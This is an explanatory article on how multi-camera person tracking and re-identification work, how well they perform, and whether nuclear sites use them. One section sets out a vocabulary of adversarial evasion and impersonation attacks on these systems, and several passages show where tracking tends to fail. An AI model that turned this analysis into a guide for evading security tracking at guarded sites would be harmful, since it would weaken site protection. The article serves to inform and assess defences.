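# Adversarial evasion of person re-identification and multi-camera tracking

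## How does a camera network follow one person from view to view?

Multi-camera tracking software follows people automatically across the views of several cameras. Each camera covers a limited area, such as a corridor or part of a car park, so a person who walks across a site appears as a series of separate sightings, often with gaps when no camera has them in view. The software joins these sightings into a single path and keeps one identity number on it. The path and its number together are called a track, and the passage of a track from one camera's view to the next is called a handoff. Most handoffs depend on person re-identification, which means judging whether two pictures show the same person.

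Neural networks make that judgement, and people can deliberately fool them by altering the image data or changing what appears in front of the lens. A confused track is a nuisance for a shop that counts visitors. It is more serious at a guarded nuclear site, which keeps a response force of armed or unarmed personnel who must reach and stop an intruder. If that force relied on an automated track that had jumped to a bystander, it would go to the wrong place.

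Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics*, that single-camera systems often lose a person's identity when something blocks the view, the person turns, or the light changes. More cameras help with all of these problems, but the system must then work out who is who each time someone crosses from one view to another.

### Inside one view

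Tracking starts with a neural network that detects people in each video frame. It returns a box around every person it finds, with a confidence score for each box. The operator or designer sets a threshold on that score. If the threshold is too low, false detections get through, and if it is too high, the system drops real people and the later steps can't match them. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Survey*, combined eight trackers with eight detectors on standard single-camera benchmarks and found that better detectors brought gains of more than 10%, while better matching strategies brought less than 5%.

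The software next estimates a person's speed and direction from their last few boxes and predicts where the box should be in the next frame. It then compares each predicted box with each new detection, usually by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 60 pixels score 60/140, or 0.43.

When several people are in view, two tracks may both match the same detection best. Suppose track 1 scores 0.9 with detection X and 0.8 with detection Y, while track 2 scores 0.8 with X and only 0.1 with Y. Pairing track 1 with X, the highest single score, leaves track 2 with Y, which is almost certainly wrong, and the scores total 1.0. Swapping the pairings gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from operations research, finds the set of pairings with the highest total. Assigning new detections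 to existing tracks in this way is called association. A detection that fits no track starts a new one, and a track that goes too long without a detection ends. The result is a tracklet, the part of a track that lies within a single view.

Trackers can do surprisingly well using only position and motion. SORT, a 2016 tracker that ignores appearance, performed nearly as well as many much newer trackers when Ma and colleagues gave them all the same detections. It struggles in crowded scenes, where people cross or disappear behind each other and their ID numbers get swapped. Later trackers such as DeepSORT therefore also compare appearance. When cameras' views do not overlap, there is no box overlap to measure between them, and tracking relies much more on appearance.

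### From a picture to a list of numbers

To compare people's appearance, the software crops the image to the box and passes the crop through a second neural network, which returns a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The length varies by system. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017) used 128 numbers in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, while the working multi-camera system that Le, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe in *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* uses 1,280. Individual numbers need not correspond to recognizable traits such as "tall" or "red jacket". The software judges similarity by the distance between embeddings, which should be small for two pictures of the same person and large for pictures of different people.

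Training is what produces that arrangement, and the usual tool is the triplet loss. *FaceNet* (2015) applied it to faces, Hermans and colleagues showed that it could beat most of the methods then in use for whole bodies, and *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026) now calls it a standard approach. Each training example has three images: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* that shows the same person, and a negative *n* that shows somebody else. With *D* for the distance between two embeddings and *m* for a chosen margin, the loss is

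$$L = \sum_{(a,p,n)} \max\bigl(0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + m\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the network to make this sum small. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the anchor lies 0.9 from the positive and 1.0 from the negative. The negative is farther away, as it should be, but by less than the margin, so the triplet contributes 0.1 and the network changes a little. If the negative were 1.5 away, the bracketed value would fall below zero, so the triplet would contribute zero and no longer affect training.

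Training on every triplet is impractical because most reach zero loss early and the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the dataset's size. Hermans and colleagues instead drew small batches, in one setup 18 people with four pictures each, and compared each picture only with the least similar image of the same person and the most similar image of anyone else in the batch. Many systems add a classification loss, which also trains the network to pick the correct person from the list of training identities. In *Person Re-ID in 2025*, Balasubramanian (2026) gives the sum of the two losses as the usual training objective for supervised models.

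Once the network is ready, comparing two people takes one line of arithmetic. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, cos(*u*,*v*), equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems scale every embedding to length one, which makes the squared straight-line distance between two embeddings 2 − 2cos(*u*,*v*). Ranking by angle and ranking by distance therefore give the same order. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96 and a squared distance of 0.08.

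Researchers usually test re-identification as a search. The image of the person they are looking for is the query, the stored images are the gallery, and the system sorts the gallery by likeness to the query. A live tracker has a harder task because its gallery is whoever is in view at the moment, and the right person may not be among them. If that person is absent, the sorted list still has someone else at the top.

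### Why the match leans on clothing

The embedding learns only the features that help tell people apart in the training images. Market-1501, the standard benchmark, holds 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University. MSMT17 is larger, with 126,441 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) lists both as having no clothing changes, along with MARS, a set of tracklets from the same raw footage as Market-1501. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes traditional methods as assuming that a person's clothes stay the same.

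When a network is trained on such pictures with the triplet loss, every positive shows the same outfit as the anchor, so a network that encodes jacket and trouser colour places the two close together. Most negatives show different clothes, so the same encoding places them further away. The loss on those triplets falls to zero without the network having to encode build, face or gait.

Training on hard examples only partly corrects the network's reliance on clothing. Hermans and colleagues remark that a network learns nothing from being shown repeatedly that people in differently coloured clothes are different people, and that it learns more from strangers who look alike. To distinguish two strangers in similar dark coats, the network has to use finer details, but these can be a bag or a pair of shoes. It would learn to discount clothing from positive pairs that show the same person in two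 different outfits, but a fixed-clothing dataset contains none.

Clothing is still a useful cue as long as people have no reason to defeat it. Over a few minutes on one site, nearly everybody keeps the same clothes on, and clothing fills most of the picture, while a distant face may cover only a handful of pixels. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) attributes the problem with this cue to gaps of more than a day. Clothes-changing re-identification has its own benchmarks, but *MINER* (2026), a method built for it, still treats fixed-clothing search as central to deployment.

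### Joining the views

How the software joins tracklets from different cameras depends first on whether the cameras' views overlap. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time* (2026) makes this distinction. Where views overlap, the software can do much of the matching by geometry, since two cameras that show a person at the same spot on the floor at the same instant are showing the same person. Where they do not, it has to rely on re-identification and information about the routes between cameras.

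Le and colleagues' system tracks people across cameras with overlapping views. It finds each person's feet and projects that point onto a floor plan. At every time step it groups detections from all cameras by the cosine distance between their embeddings, with a limit on how far apart they can be on the plan, and it never groups two detections from the same camera. It then matches each group to the tracks from the previous step, mainly by checking whether the group's local identity numbers were together in that step. When a person disappears from every view, the system marks the track as lost. It will reconnect a lost track only to someone within a certain radius of where the track ended, and this radius grows with time. The number of consecutive matches needed to revive the track also grows, which is sensible because a wider circle takes in more people.

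When there are gaps between the areas that cameras cover, designers represent the layout as a graph, with cameras as points and possible passages as arrows. *ARGOS* (2026) does this for a factory dataset with 16 cameras. Some arrows join cameras that share a field of view, so the transition takes almost no time. Others represent a door or short passage that people clear in under two seconds, and the rest represent longer walks. Each arrow has statistics on how long the transition took in recorded movements.

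Those travel times are easy to obtain, and researchers have used them as evidence for years. *Spatial-Temporal Person Re-identification* (2018) estimated how probable a match is at each time difference for every pair of cameras, then smoothed the estimates so that someone who walks at an unusual pace can still be matched. *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (2025) similarly pairs the zone where vehicles leave one view with the zone where they enter the next, fits a curve of travel times to that pair, and weighs the curve against cosine similarity. Its travel times come from matches that the software itself made under strict appearance thresholds, so nobody has to label them by hand, but any systematic mistake in those matches also affects the curve.

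### Match or wait

When someone appears in the next view, the system has a forecast of where and when a tracked person should reappear, and a comparison of how the two look. *ReWorld-Track* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines these using ordinary Bayesian updating, with the added option of leaving the new arrival unmatched for now.

Each candidate *j* gets a prior η<sub>j</sub>, the probability that the tracked person would turn up at that camera, at that moment and in that part of the image. Whatever probability is left over, η<sub>0</sub>, goes to waiting. It covers the chance that the person is still between cameras, that the detector missed them, or that they are in a view that is out of service. Each candidate also gets a likelihood ratio L<sub>j</sub>, which states how much more probable the observed likeness is if this is the tracked person than if it is someone else. A ratio of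 1 means that the likeness tells nothing either way, and that is the value for waiting. (Wu and colleagues also feed the candidate's motion, the detector's confidence and a written description of the target into the ratio. The appearance part is enough to follow the logic.) The weight of each option is its prior times its ratio, divided by the total:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\eta_j L_j}{\eta_0 + \sum_k \eta_k L_k}, \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{\eta_0}{\eta_0 + \sum_k \eta_k L_k}$$

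In an invented example, the system is following person A. A and a bystander, B, are now in view, with priors of 0.5 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 is for waiting. A looks a lot like the stored images of A, with a ratio of 8, while B looks slightly like them, with a ratio of 2. In the right half of the table, A's ratio drops to 0.5, while the priors and B's ratio stay the same.

| Option | Prior | Ratio | Product | Weight | Ratio after the drop | Product | Weight |
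|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the right person | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| B, a bystander | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

At first, A is clearly ahead. After A's ratio drops to 0.5, B leads with 0.42, although nothing about B has changed. A system that must choose someone now picks B, the wrong person. Its choice would even appear fairly confident, because removing the waiting option and rescaling the weights raises B's share to 0.62. A system that accepts a match only at 0.7 or above waits for the next frames. For B to reach that threshold while A's ratio stays at 0.5, B's ratio would have to rise from 2 to about 6.4.

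The prior also protects against false matches. Suppose someone who looks just like A, again with a ratio of 8, appears alone at a place and time with a prior of 0.02. The weight is only 0.14, so the system waits. The same arithmetic lowers the weight for the right person when the forecast is wrong, so a poor model of the site's routes makes the system miss real matches.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the person keeps moving before the system settles on a match. Wu and colleagues require a candidate to clear both a threshold and a margin over the runner-up on two successive updates, at ten updates a second. In their pedestrian tests, removing the option to wait made matches faster but more than doubled the rate of false ones. How long a system should wait depends on how harmful a wrong match is compared with a late one, which the formula does not specify.

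The absence of a sighting is also evidence of where a person went. Suppose two routes are equally likely, and a working camera on one of them would have shown the person by now with probability 0.8 if they had gone that way. Nobody has appeared there, and it is too early to expect anyone on the other route. The weight of the watched route falls from 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. If the camera had been down, the two weights would have stayed equal. Wu and colleagues build this distinction into their tracker. Their tracker also carries the weights of all the options forward to the next forecast, whether or not it has accepted a match, because mistakes compound. A tracker that accepts B and discards the alternatives starts storing pictures of B as if they were A, and predicting the next camera from B's location.

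### How researchers score it

Two families of scores are in use, one for re-identification as a search and one for whole tracks.

Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also reflects where the other correct images rank. Each correct image gets a score, which is the fraction of images from the top of the ranking down to that image that are correct. A query's average precision is the mean of those scores, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries. If a query has two correct images, at ranks 1 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If the second is at rank 100 instead, average precision drops to 0.51. Both cases are full successes under Rank-1, even though the image at rank 100 might well be the view from the next camera.

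The simplest way to score tracking over time is to count identity switches, in which a track's number passes to another person or a person receives a new number. IDF1 is calculated over the whole recording. It pairs each real path with at most one of the system's tracks, choosing the pairing that gives the best score, and counts only the detections inside those pairs as correct. *MOTChallenge* (2020), which describes a widely used single-camera benchmark, expresses IDF1 as the number of correctly identified detections divided by the average of the real and reported numbers of detections.

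HOTA, short for higher order tracking accuracy, comes from Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*. It is the geometric mean of two accuracies:

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}$$

DetA, the detection accuracy, is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and spurious detections. AssA, the association accuracy, measures how well the real path and the reported track through each correct detection coincide over the full recording, averaged over all correct detections. The published figure is then averaged over 19 thresholds for how closely a reported box must fit the real one.

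These scores can differ widely for the same tracking result. For example, a system might detect one person with a perfect box in all 100 frames but make one identity switch, changing the person's number from 7 to 12 after frame 60. MOTA, an older score, divides the total number of misses, spurious detections and switches by the number of real detections and subtracts the result from 1, giving 0.99. IDF1 is 0.60, because only the 60 frames under number 7 count. AssA is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and HOTA is 0.72. If the number changes again at frame 80, IDF1 stays at 0.60 because the longest piece is still 60 frames, while HOTA falls to 0.66. Luiten and colleagues argue for similar reasons that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to association.

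IDF1 and HOTA cover everybody in the scene. Someone who needs to follow one intruder cares more about single handoffs, which Wu and colleagues measure with two rates. Handoff accuracy is the share of handoffs after which the system picks up the right person in time, which in their protocol means within five seconds of the person's first visible frame in the new view. A wrong first choice counts as a failure even if the system corrects it later. The false match rate covers the time when the target is out of view. They check the system twice a second during that time and report the share of checks at which it has accepted somebody else as the target. The two rates cannot be added because one is a share of handoffs and the other a share of checks. Both are needed, because a tracker that accepts matches too readily can score well on handoff accuracy while making many false matches.

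### The vocabulary of attacks

Everything so far assumes that people behave as if the cameras were not there. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the matching fail. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes the usual ways of classifying these attacks.

An evasion attack succeeds when the system fails to match a person to their own earlier images, whatever answer it gives instead. An impersonation attack has to make the system match someone to a chosen other person, which is generally harder. In the invented example above, evasion would lower A's ratio from 8 to 0.5, while impersonation would raise someone else's ratio until the system accepted them as A. Some writers use "evasion" more loosely for any attack on a trained model, as opposed to poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the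 training data.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and internal parameters and can compute exactly how each change to an image moves the embedding. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either work from the system's outputs or develop the attack on a different model and hope it carries over. The type of attack matters when interpreting a result, because a high white-box success rate is for an attacker who already has a copy of the network.

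Finally, attacks can be digital or physical. A digital attack alters the image data after the camera has recorded it, so it requires access to the video feed or stored files. A physical attack alters what the camera sees, for example with something printed or worn, and has to work at a distance, in changing light, and as the cloth folds and the person moves.

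## Do nuclear sites use automated camera handoff today?

Nuclear sites may already use automated camera handoff, in which software follows an intruder live from one camera to the next, but a limited search of reports from US national laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no site that does. This is only weak evidence that none do, since sites have good reason to keep their protection confidential. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, note that even nuclear security organizations often know little about each other's experience with new technology.

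Airports can be more open about their camera systems than nuclear sites. Yamanouchi (2026), in *How AI is used in the Atlanta airport’s vast surveillance camera network*, reports that the airport uses AI with thousands of cameras, including in its terminals and at the curbside, and credits the technology with quicker responses to possible security problems. Using AI on many cameras does not require handoff, though, since software can detect an unattended bag in each view without comparing views.

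At a nuclear site, "AI video" could likewise mean any of several jobs, and the public evidence differs for each.

| Job | What the software has to do | Time available | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards video review | Find movements of nuclear material in recordings | Hours or days, after the event | AI already helps with review; matching objects across cameras has reached laboratory tests |
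| Insider monitoring | Notice when an authorized person does something unusual | Minutes to days | Some US facilities tracked worn tags in the 1990s; AI video analysis appears in reviews and proposals |
| Perimeter detection | Notice that someone is crossing the boundary | Seconds | One trial of commercial video analytics |
| Live intruder tracking | Keep one identity number on a moving person through every handoff | Seconds, at each handoff | None found |

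### Reviewing safeguards video

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Cameras record material as it moves through a facility, and inspectors later review the footage to confirm that the movements match what the operator declared. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 outside experts, lists this review among the tasks where AI already brings gains. According to the summary, AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and using newer models to detect unexpected movements was still an idea to explore.

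The published nuclear work closest to camera handoff also comes from safeguards and concerns tracking objects. In *Using Machine Learning to Track Objects Across Cameras*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) aimed to help inspectors by matching the same object in different views. They expected this to be harder than matching people or vehicles, because two items of the same type, such as spent fuel casks (the heavy containers that hold used reactor fuel), can look identical.

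Researchers tested an object re-identification method on boxes at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Indoors, five cameras filmed one box on a crane, one on a forklift and three on the floor. Outdoors, a forklift carried a box in and out of a building. The model compared two images to predict whether they showed the same object. It also used each box's surroundings, because heavy items need a crane, forklift or truck to move them. One neural network processed the boxes and another their surroundings, and a final step combined the features from both to make the prediction. The researchers marked the position of every box beforehand, so the results don't include any errors a detector would have made.

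They scored the verdicts by precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. When the model was trained and tested on the same box indoors, the results were almost perfect. On a box it had not seen in training, precision stayed reasonably high but recall fell. A tracker with that weakness would tend to lose an object more often than confuse it with another.

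Changing the scene lowered the model's score much more. After training on the indoor crane box, the model scored an F1 of only 20% on the outdoor forklift box. It scored 55% after training on the indoor forklift box, probably because those pictures also showed a forklift carrying much the same load. Adding a small number of outdoor pictures to the training set raised the two scores to 66% and 70%, and varying the rotation and brightness of the training pictures raised the second to 74%.

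In a separate preliminary test, Lin and colleagues trained their model on 982 outdoor images and used a technique that aligns the features of two scenes without labels for the new one. On 283 indoor images, the top-ranked match was correct 83.3% of the time (Rank-1), and a correct image was always among the top five. The test included so few different boxes that these figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a hall with dozens of matching casks.

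An inspector can replay the footage and correct a wrong match, but a guard following a live track may have only seconds to notice one.

### What identical boxes imply for people in uniform

Re-identification networks most readily use clothing to tell people apart, but staff at many industrial sites wear the same overalls and helmets. This should pull the likelihood ratio in the previous section's matching formula towards 1, because a colleague is almost as likely as the tracked person to produce a strong match.

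Suppose the system is following one worker, and a colleague in the same overalls appears alone where the worker was expected. The system starts with a probability of 0.5 that the colleague is the worker, and it requires 0.7 to accept a match. If the likelihood ratio for their similar appearance is 1, the probability stays at 0.5 and the system waits for more evidence. But software that learned its ratios from people in everyday clothes may still treat the similarity as strong evidence. With a ratio of 8, the probability rises to 0.89, and the system accepts the wrong person.

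Lin and colleagues could partly compensate for identical boxes by looking at the crane or forklift carrying them, but they point out that people move without a carrier. To tell uniformed staff apart, the system has to rely on routes, timing and whatever the clothing leaves visible, such as height, gait or face, though protective clothing can hide some of these features too. Two people in matching overalls still differ more than two casks of the same design, so the box experiments suggest that uniforms make tracking harder, but not how much harder.

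*Multi-Camera Industrial Open-Set Person Re-Identification and Tracking* points out that most existing methods compare people with a fixed gallery, but operators of real industrial sites often cannot know in advance who will appear. Blocked views and the need for real-time results also limit the use of off-the-shelf methods. A high score on a street or campus benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a system is ready for a plant.

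### Monitoring people who belong on the site

Automated tracking of staff at nuclear facilities dates back to at least the 1990s. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, developed the Personnel and Material Tracking System (PAMTRAK) to protect sensitive parts and material from theft by insiders. The 1996 conference paper *PAMTRAK* describes a real-time system, already in use at selected US Department of Energy facilities, that followed tags worn by staff and monitored sensors attached to the material. According to *The PAMTRAK system and its operational issues*, the system tracked people with radio-frequency and infrared sensors.

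Tags avoid the re-identification problem because each one supplies an identity directly, so the system does not have to compare two images. They are useful for monitoring authorized staff, but an outsider would not have one.

Sandia also worked on camera tracking. A 1994 conference paper, *An image processing system for the monitoring of special nuclear material*, presents a video system that needed no tags. One part used several cameras to track people in an area. It could detect unauthorized people and help enforce the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to work alone with sensitive material. Two other parts watched for movements of material and kept an inventory of it. At the time, Sandia had connected only the part that detected material movements to PAMTRAK. *New PAMTRAK video and interface capabilities* likewise describes adding video motion detection to PAMTRAK, a system meant to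 reduce the number of manual inventories. The documented installations thus tracked people by their tags, even though Sandia had already built a camera-based alternative.

Current work on insider threats looks for unusual behavior. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reviewed research and commercial products that nuclear facilities use or could use in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, and sorted them by purpose. One group analyzes surveillance video to judge whether a movement or activity is unusual for that person or place. Their examples include products from Actuate, Verkada and BriefCam, though they say only that these "purport" to do this. They present the examples as products on the market or research in progress, which is not evidence that any nuclear site has bought them.

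The review also rules out using AI to predict who will become an insider threat, partly because real cases are rare. Suppose a system judges each worker's day correctly 99% of the time, and one day in 10,000 involves a real incident. Over 10,000 worker-days, it would probably catch the incident but also raise about 100 false alarms. Baweja and colleagues want a person to investigate every alert before anyone acts on it.

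The list of contributions to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Application of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security*, held in Vienna in October 2025, contained six abstracts about a month beforehand. In the relevant one, researchers from the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission propose combining access logs, CCTV footage and patterns of staff behavior to detect insider threats at radiological facilities. They outline a phased introduction and report no working system.

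None of the six abstracts covers tracking between cameras. One describes software already in use, a Thai program that helps officials identify radioactive material found outside regulatory control. The others cover attacks on industrial control networks, identification of radioactive isotopes, a prototype inspection robot and the detection of forged images. Six abstracts are too few to represent the field, but nothing in them suggests that automated handoff was a common project.

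### From the perimeter to a live track

Perimeter detection is simpler than tracking because the software only has to detect that someone is there, without matching them to a person another camera showed a minute earlier.

Baweja, Jain and Evans gathered the views of 15 experts from US national laboratories on how the US Office of International Nuclear Security should approach AI. Most of them chose physical security monitoring as a priority, and saw potential for AI in video surveillance, perimeter detection and alarm assessment (deciding whether an alarm is real). One expert had led a trial of commercial video analytics against simulated intrusions at a perimeter with detection and assessment equipment, but the report does not give the results.

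The same expert warned that comparing correct detections and false alarms across products takes a careful method. For example, a product that detects 95% of simulated intrusions may just have a lower alarm threshold than one that detects 90%. The comparison is fair only if both products are tested on the same scenes and at the same false alarm rate.

The experts also suggested an integrated testbed where specialists could evaluate cameras, video analytics and access control under standard conditions, but this was only a proposal in September 2025. Some experts advised against extensive training for partner countries before operational use of AI was established, which suggests they did not yet regard such use as routine. Baweja and colleagues do not report any test of handoff between cameras.

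Some commercial video systems offer a function that comes closer to automated handoff, usually called appearance search. An operator selects a person in one view, and the software lists similar-looking people from other cameras. This is the query-and-gallery search that re-identification researchers test, with an operator to reject the wrong results. It can help reconstruct someone's route after an event. Offering appearance search does not show that a product can perform live handoff, which would require the software to rank the right person first within seconds, recognize when that person is not in view, and repeat this at every camera along the route.

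### What these sources say about deliberate attacks

None of the nuclear security sources above measures how well a camera tracker withstands an adversarial attack. In their insider-threat review, Baweja and colleagues list adversarial AI among the new threats that AI systems introduce. For automated access control and security patrols, they recommend overlapping protections and regular penetration testing, in which qualified outsiders try to defeat the system. They report no such test themselves. The expert consultation also treats AI as a possible new route of attack, and its proposed testbed would examine the risk of adversarial use.

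The IAEA's planned topics for the technical meeting included computer vision in surveillance, adversarial attacks on AI models and overreliance on automated decisions. Of the abstracts submitted by late September, the closest to an attack on images is by Hani Mahmoud and Walla Elhady in Egypt, who tested a detector of forged images and documents. Its average accuracy was above 98.5% for most kinds of manipulation. The detector addresses digital attacks, since it judges whether someone has altered a file. If someone wore an adversarial pattern in front of a camera, the recording would contain no forgery to find.

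*Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, December 2020), written for the same US office, addressed the weaknesses of AI itself. Another Idaho National Laboratory report from that month (INL, 2020) found that none of the cybersecurity standards then available explicitly covered vulnerabilities specific to AI.

On 30 April 2025, the IAEA approved a research project, *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025), and invited research organizations from all its member states to take part, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The project aims to identify vulnerabilities in AI systems meant for nuclear security, along with protections and ways to assess them. Its description covers data manipulation during development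 or deployment and the need to protect training data, but not camera tracking or worn patterns. In August 2025, the IAEA was still collecting or evaluating proposals. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) adds that the agency was preparing a technical document on the safety and security implications of AI in nuclear installations.

Other recent work on AI and nuclear security has focused instead on how general-purpose AI models might help an attacker. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) summarize a project on that risk in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, and state that it deliberately left out the vulnerabilities of AI systems built into nuclear facilities.

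## How often is the track lost when nobody is trying to break it?

Wu and colleagues' tracker, ReWorld-Track, failed at about one handoff in six in a 2026 test on pedestrians who were not trying to evade tracking. Re-identification scores imply fewer errors. *Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Rank-1 accuracy of 96.5% on Market-1501 and 86.8% on MSMT17. An attack on a tracker should be judged against the handoff failure rate, because some handoffs that fail under attack would have failed anyway.

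### Why image-matching scores are higher

Zhang and colleagues search the gallery in two steps. A conventional re-identification network picks the five most similar images, then a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judges whether each one shows the person in the query. The Market-1501 benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Training the vision-language model for the task raised Rank-1 by only 0.2 points, and an older rival method already scored 96.8%.

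A Market-1501 search is easier than a handoff between cameras. The gallery holds an average of about 17 pictures of the right person, and Rank-1 counts the search as correct if any one of them is ranked first. A live tracker may have only a single poor view. Every Market-1501 picture is also cropped around a person, so missed detections can't affect the result.

The network has also usually trained on pictures from the same cameras. Woo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MTMMC*, measured how much this helps. A standard re-identification model scored 95.3% on the Market-1501 test after training on that dataset's training images, but only 64.3% after training on MSMT17 and 66.5% after training on their own dataset. The people in the test were new to the model in all three cases, so the drop of about 30 points comes from the change of training data.

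The scoring rules can also raise benchmark scores, as Fauzan, Doan and colleagues (2026) found when they audited Market-1501 in *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking*. The benchmark ignores gallery pictures of the right person from the query's own camera but keeps that camera's pictures of everybody else, so every scored picture from that camera is a wrong answer. Moving those pictures down the ranking raised mAP by 2.19 points without using any information about people or routes. This would work poorly in a live tracker, because people do leave a camera's view and return to it.

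When Fauzan and colleagues added a properly normalized estimate of how likely each camera pair and time gap was, mAP rose by another 3.43 points. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the training timestamps, which confirms that it depended on when people actually moved. It came mostly from queries whose correct matches were in the same video sequence.

### One handoff at a time

Wu and colleagues ran their pedestrian test on MTMMC, a dataset that Woo and colleagues recorded with 16 cameras at a campus and a factory. It has 25 scenarios of five and a half minutes each, for which a total of 623 paid actors improvised ordinary activities such as moving luggage or playing ball.

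The test covered 2,749 handoffs from a scene kept out of training. Wu and colleagues excluded handoffs between overlapping views and required a gap of at least half a second. The tracker started with a box around the target and a short written description, then had five seconds to find the target again at each handoff.

The tracker succeeded in 2,297 of 2,749 handoffs, an accuracy of 83.56%. The mean delay was 1.03 seconds, excluding the 452 failures. While targets were out of view, the tracker had accepted the wrong person at 524 of 10,683 half-second checks, a false match rate of 4.90%. That is about one false match for every five handoffs, although a single mistake can last for several checks and be counted each time.

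A simpler tracker that matched people by appearance alone was 66.42% accurate, with 11.17% false matches. Adding typical travel times raised its accuracy to 71.26%. These trackers used general-purpose image features, which may have limited their accuracy. Another tracker, built around a specialized re-identification network, reached 78.06%, far below the Rank-1 scores such networks achieve on Market-1501.

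Scores for complete paths are lower still. ReWorld-Track's IDF1 was 58.12% and its HOTA was 45.36%. Poor detection accounts for much of the low HOTA. Detection accuracy was 44.37%, so even perfect association would have left HOTA at no more than about 67%.

Handoff accuracy also depended heavily on the conditions. Wu and colleagues sorted handoffs by how long the person was out of view:

| Time out of view | ReWorld-Track | Simpler tracker with a memory of appearance |
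|---|---|---|
| 0.5–2 seconds | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| 2–4 seconds | 86.0% | 80.2% |
| 4–8 seconds | 80.8% | 71.1% |
| More than 8 seconds | 72.9% | 57.4% |

Look-alikes had a similar effect. Accuracy was 92.2% when the target was easy to tell from the nearest competitor, but fell to 74.1% when the two looked much the same. Without the written description, accuracy in the look-alike cases was 63.2%.

In another comparison, accuracy was 85.1% on a camera layout from the tracker's training data, 80.6% with unfamiliar cameras and 74.6% on an unfamiliar layout. The tracker still received a map of which cameras connect, but it had no training data showing how people move through that place. A newly equipped site would also lack this data until it had recorded and labelled its own footage.

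Even these figures may overstate the tracker's accuracy. On a separate group of 1,059 handoffs from scenes kept out of training, accuracy was only 68.65%. The scene in the main test was also new to the tracker, but accuracy there was 15 points higher. A single average is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at any particular site.

### What waiting costs and what it prevents

To measure how much the option to wait helps, Wu and colleagues set its prior to zero and retrained the tracker. The tracker then divided all of the probability among the people in view, even when the target was still walking between cameras.

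The table compares that version with the full tracker at three acceptance thresholds.

| Version | Handoff accuracy | False matches | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | 85.05% | 12.74% | 0.61 s |
| Full tracker, threshold 0.50 | 85.12% | 9.40% | 0.72 s |
| Full tracker, threshold 0.80 (main test) | 83.56% | 4.90% | 1.03 s |
| Full tracker, threshold 0.95 | 76.94% | 2.49% | 1.52 s |

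Without the option to wait, the tracker picked up the right person slightly more often and about 0.4 seconds sooner. It made 41 more correct handoffs but also about 840 more false checks, or roughly 20 for each additional correct handoff. HOTA fell slightly, from 45.36 to 44.98.

Lowering the threshold while keeping the option to wait is a better way to get more correct handoffs than removing that option. At a threshold of 0.50, the full tracker was as accurate as the version without waiting and made about a quarter fewer false matches. Its only disadvantage was that it took a tenth of a second longer.

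Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 nearly halved the false matches but lost 182 correct handoffs. That can be worthwhile if an operator is watching, because a track marked as lost prompts them to search the other views.

### Several handoffs in a row

A person who crosses a large site passes through many views, and one failure is enough to break the track. If each handoff succeeded independently with probability 0.836, the chance of three successes in a row would be

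$$0.836^3 \approx 0.58$$

Five in a row would succeed about 41% of the time. At the 74.6% accuracy measured on an unfamiliar layout, three in a row would succeed about 42% of the time.

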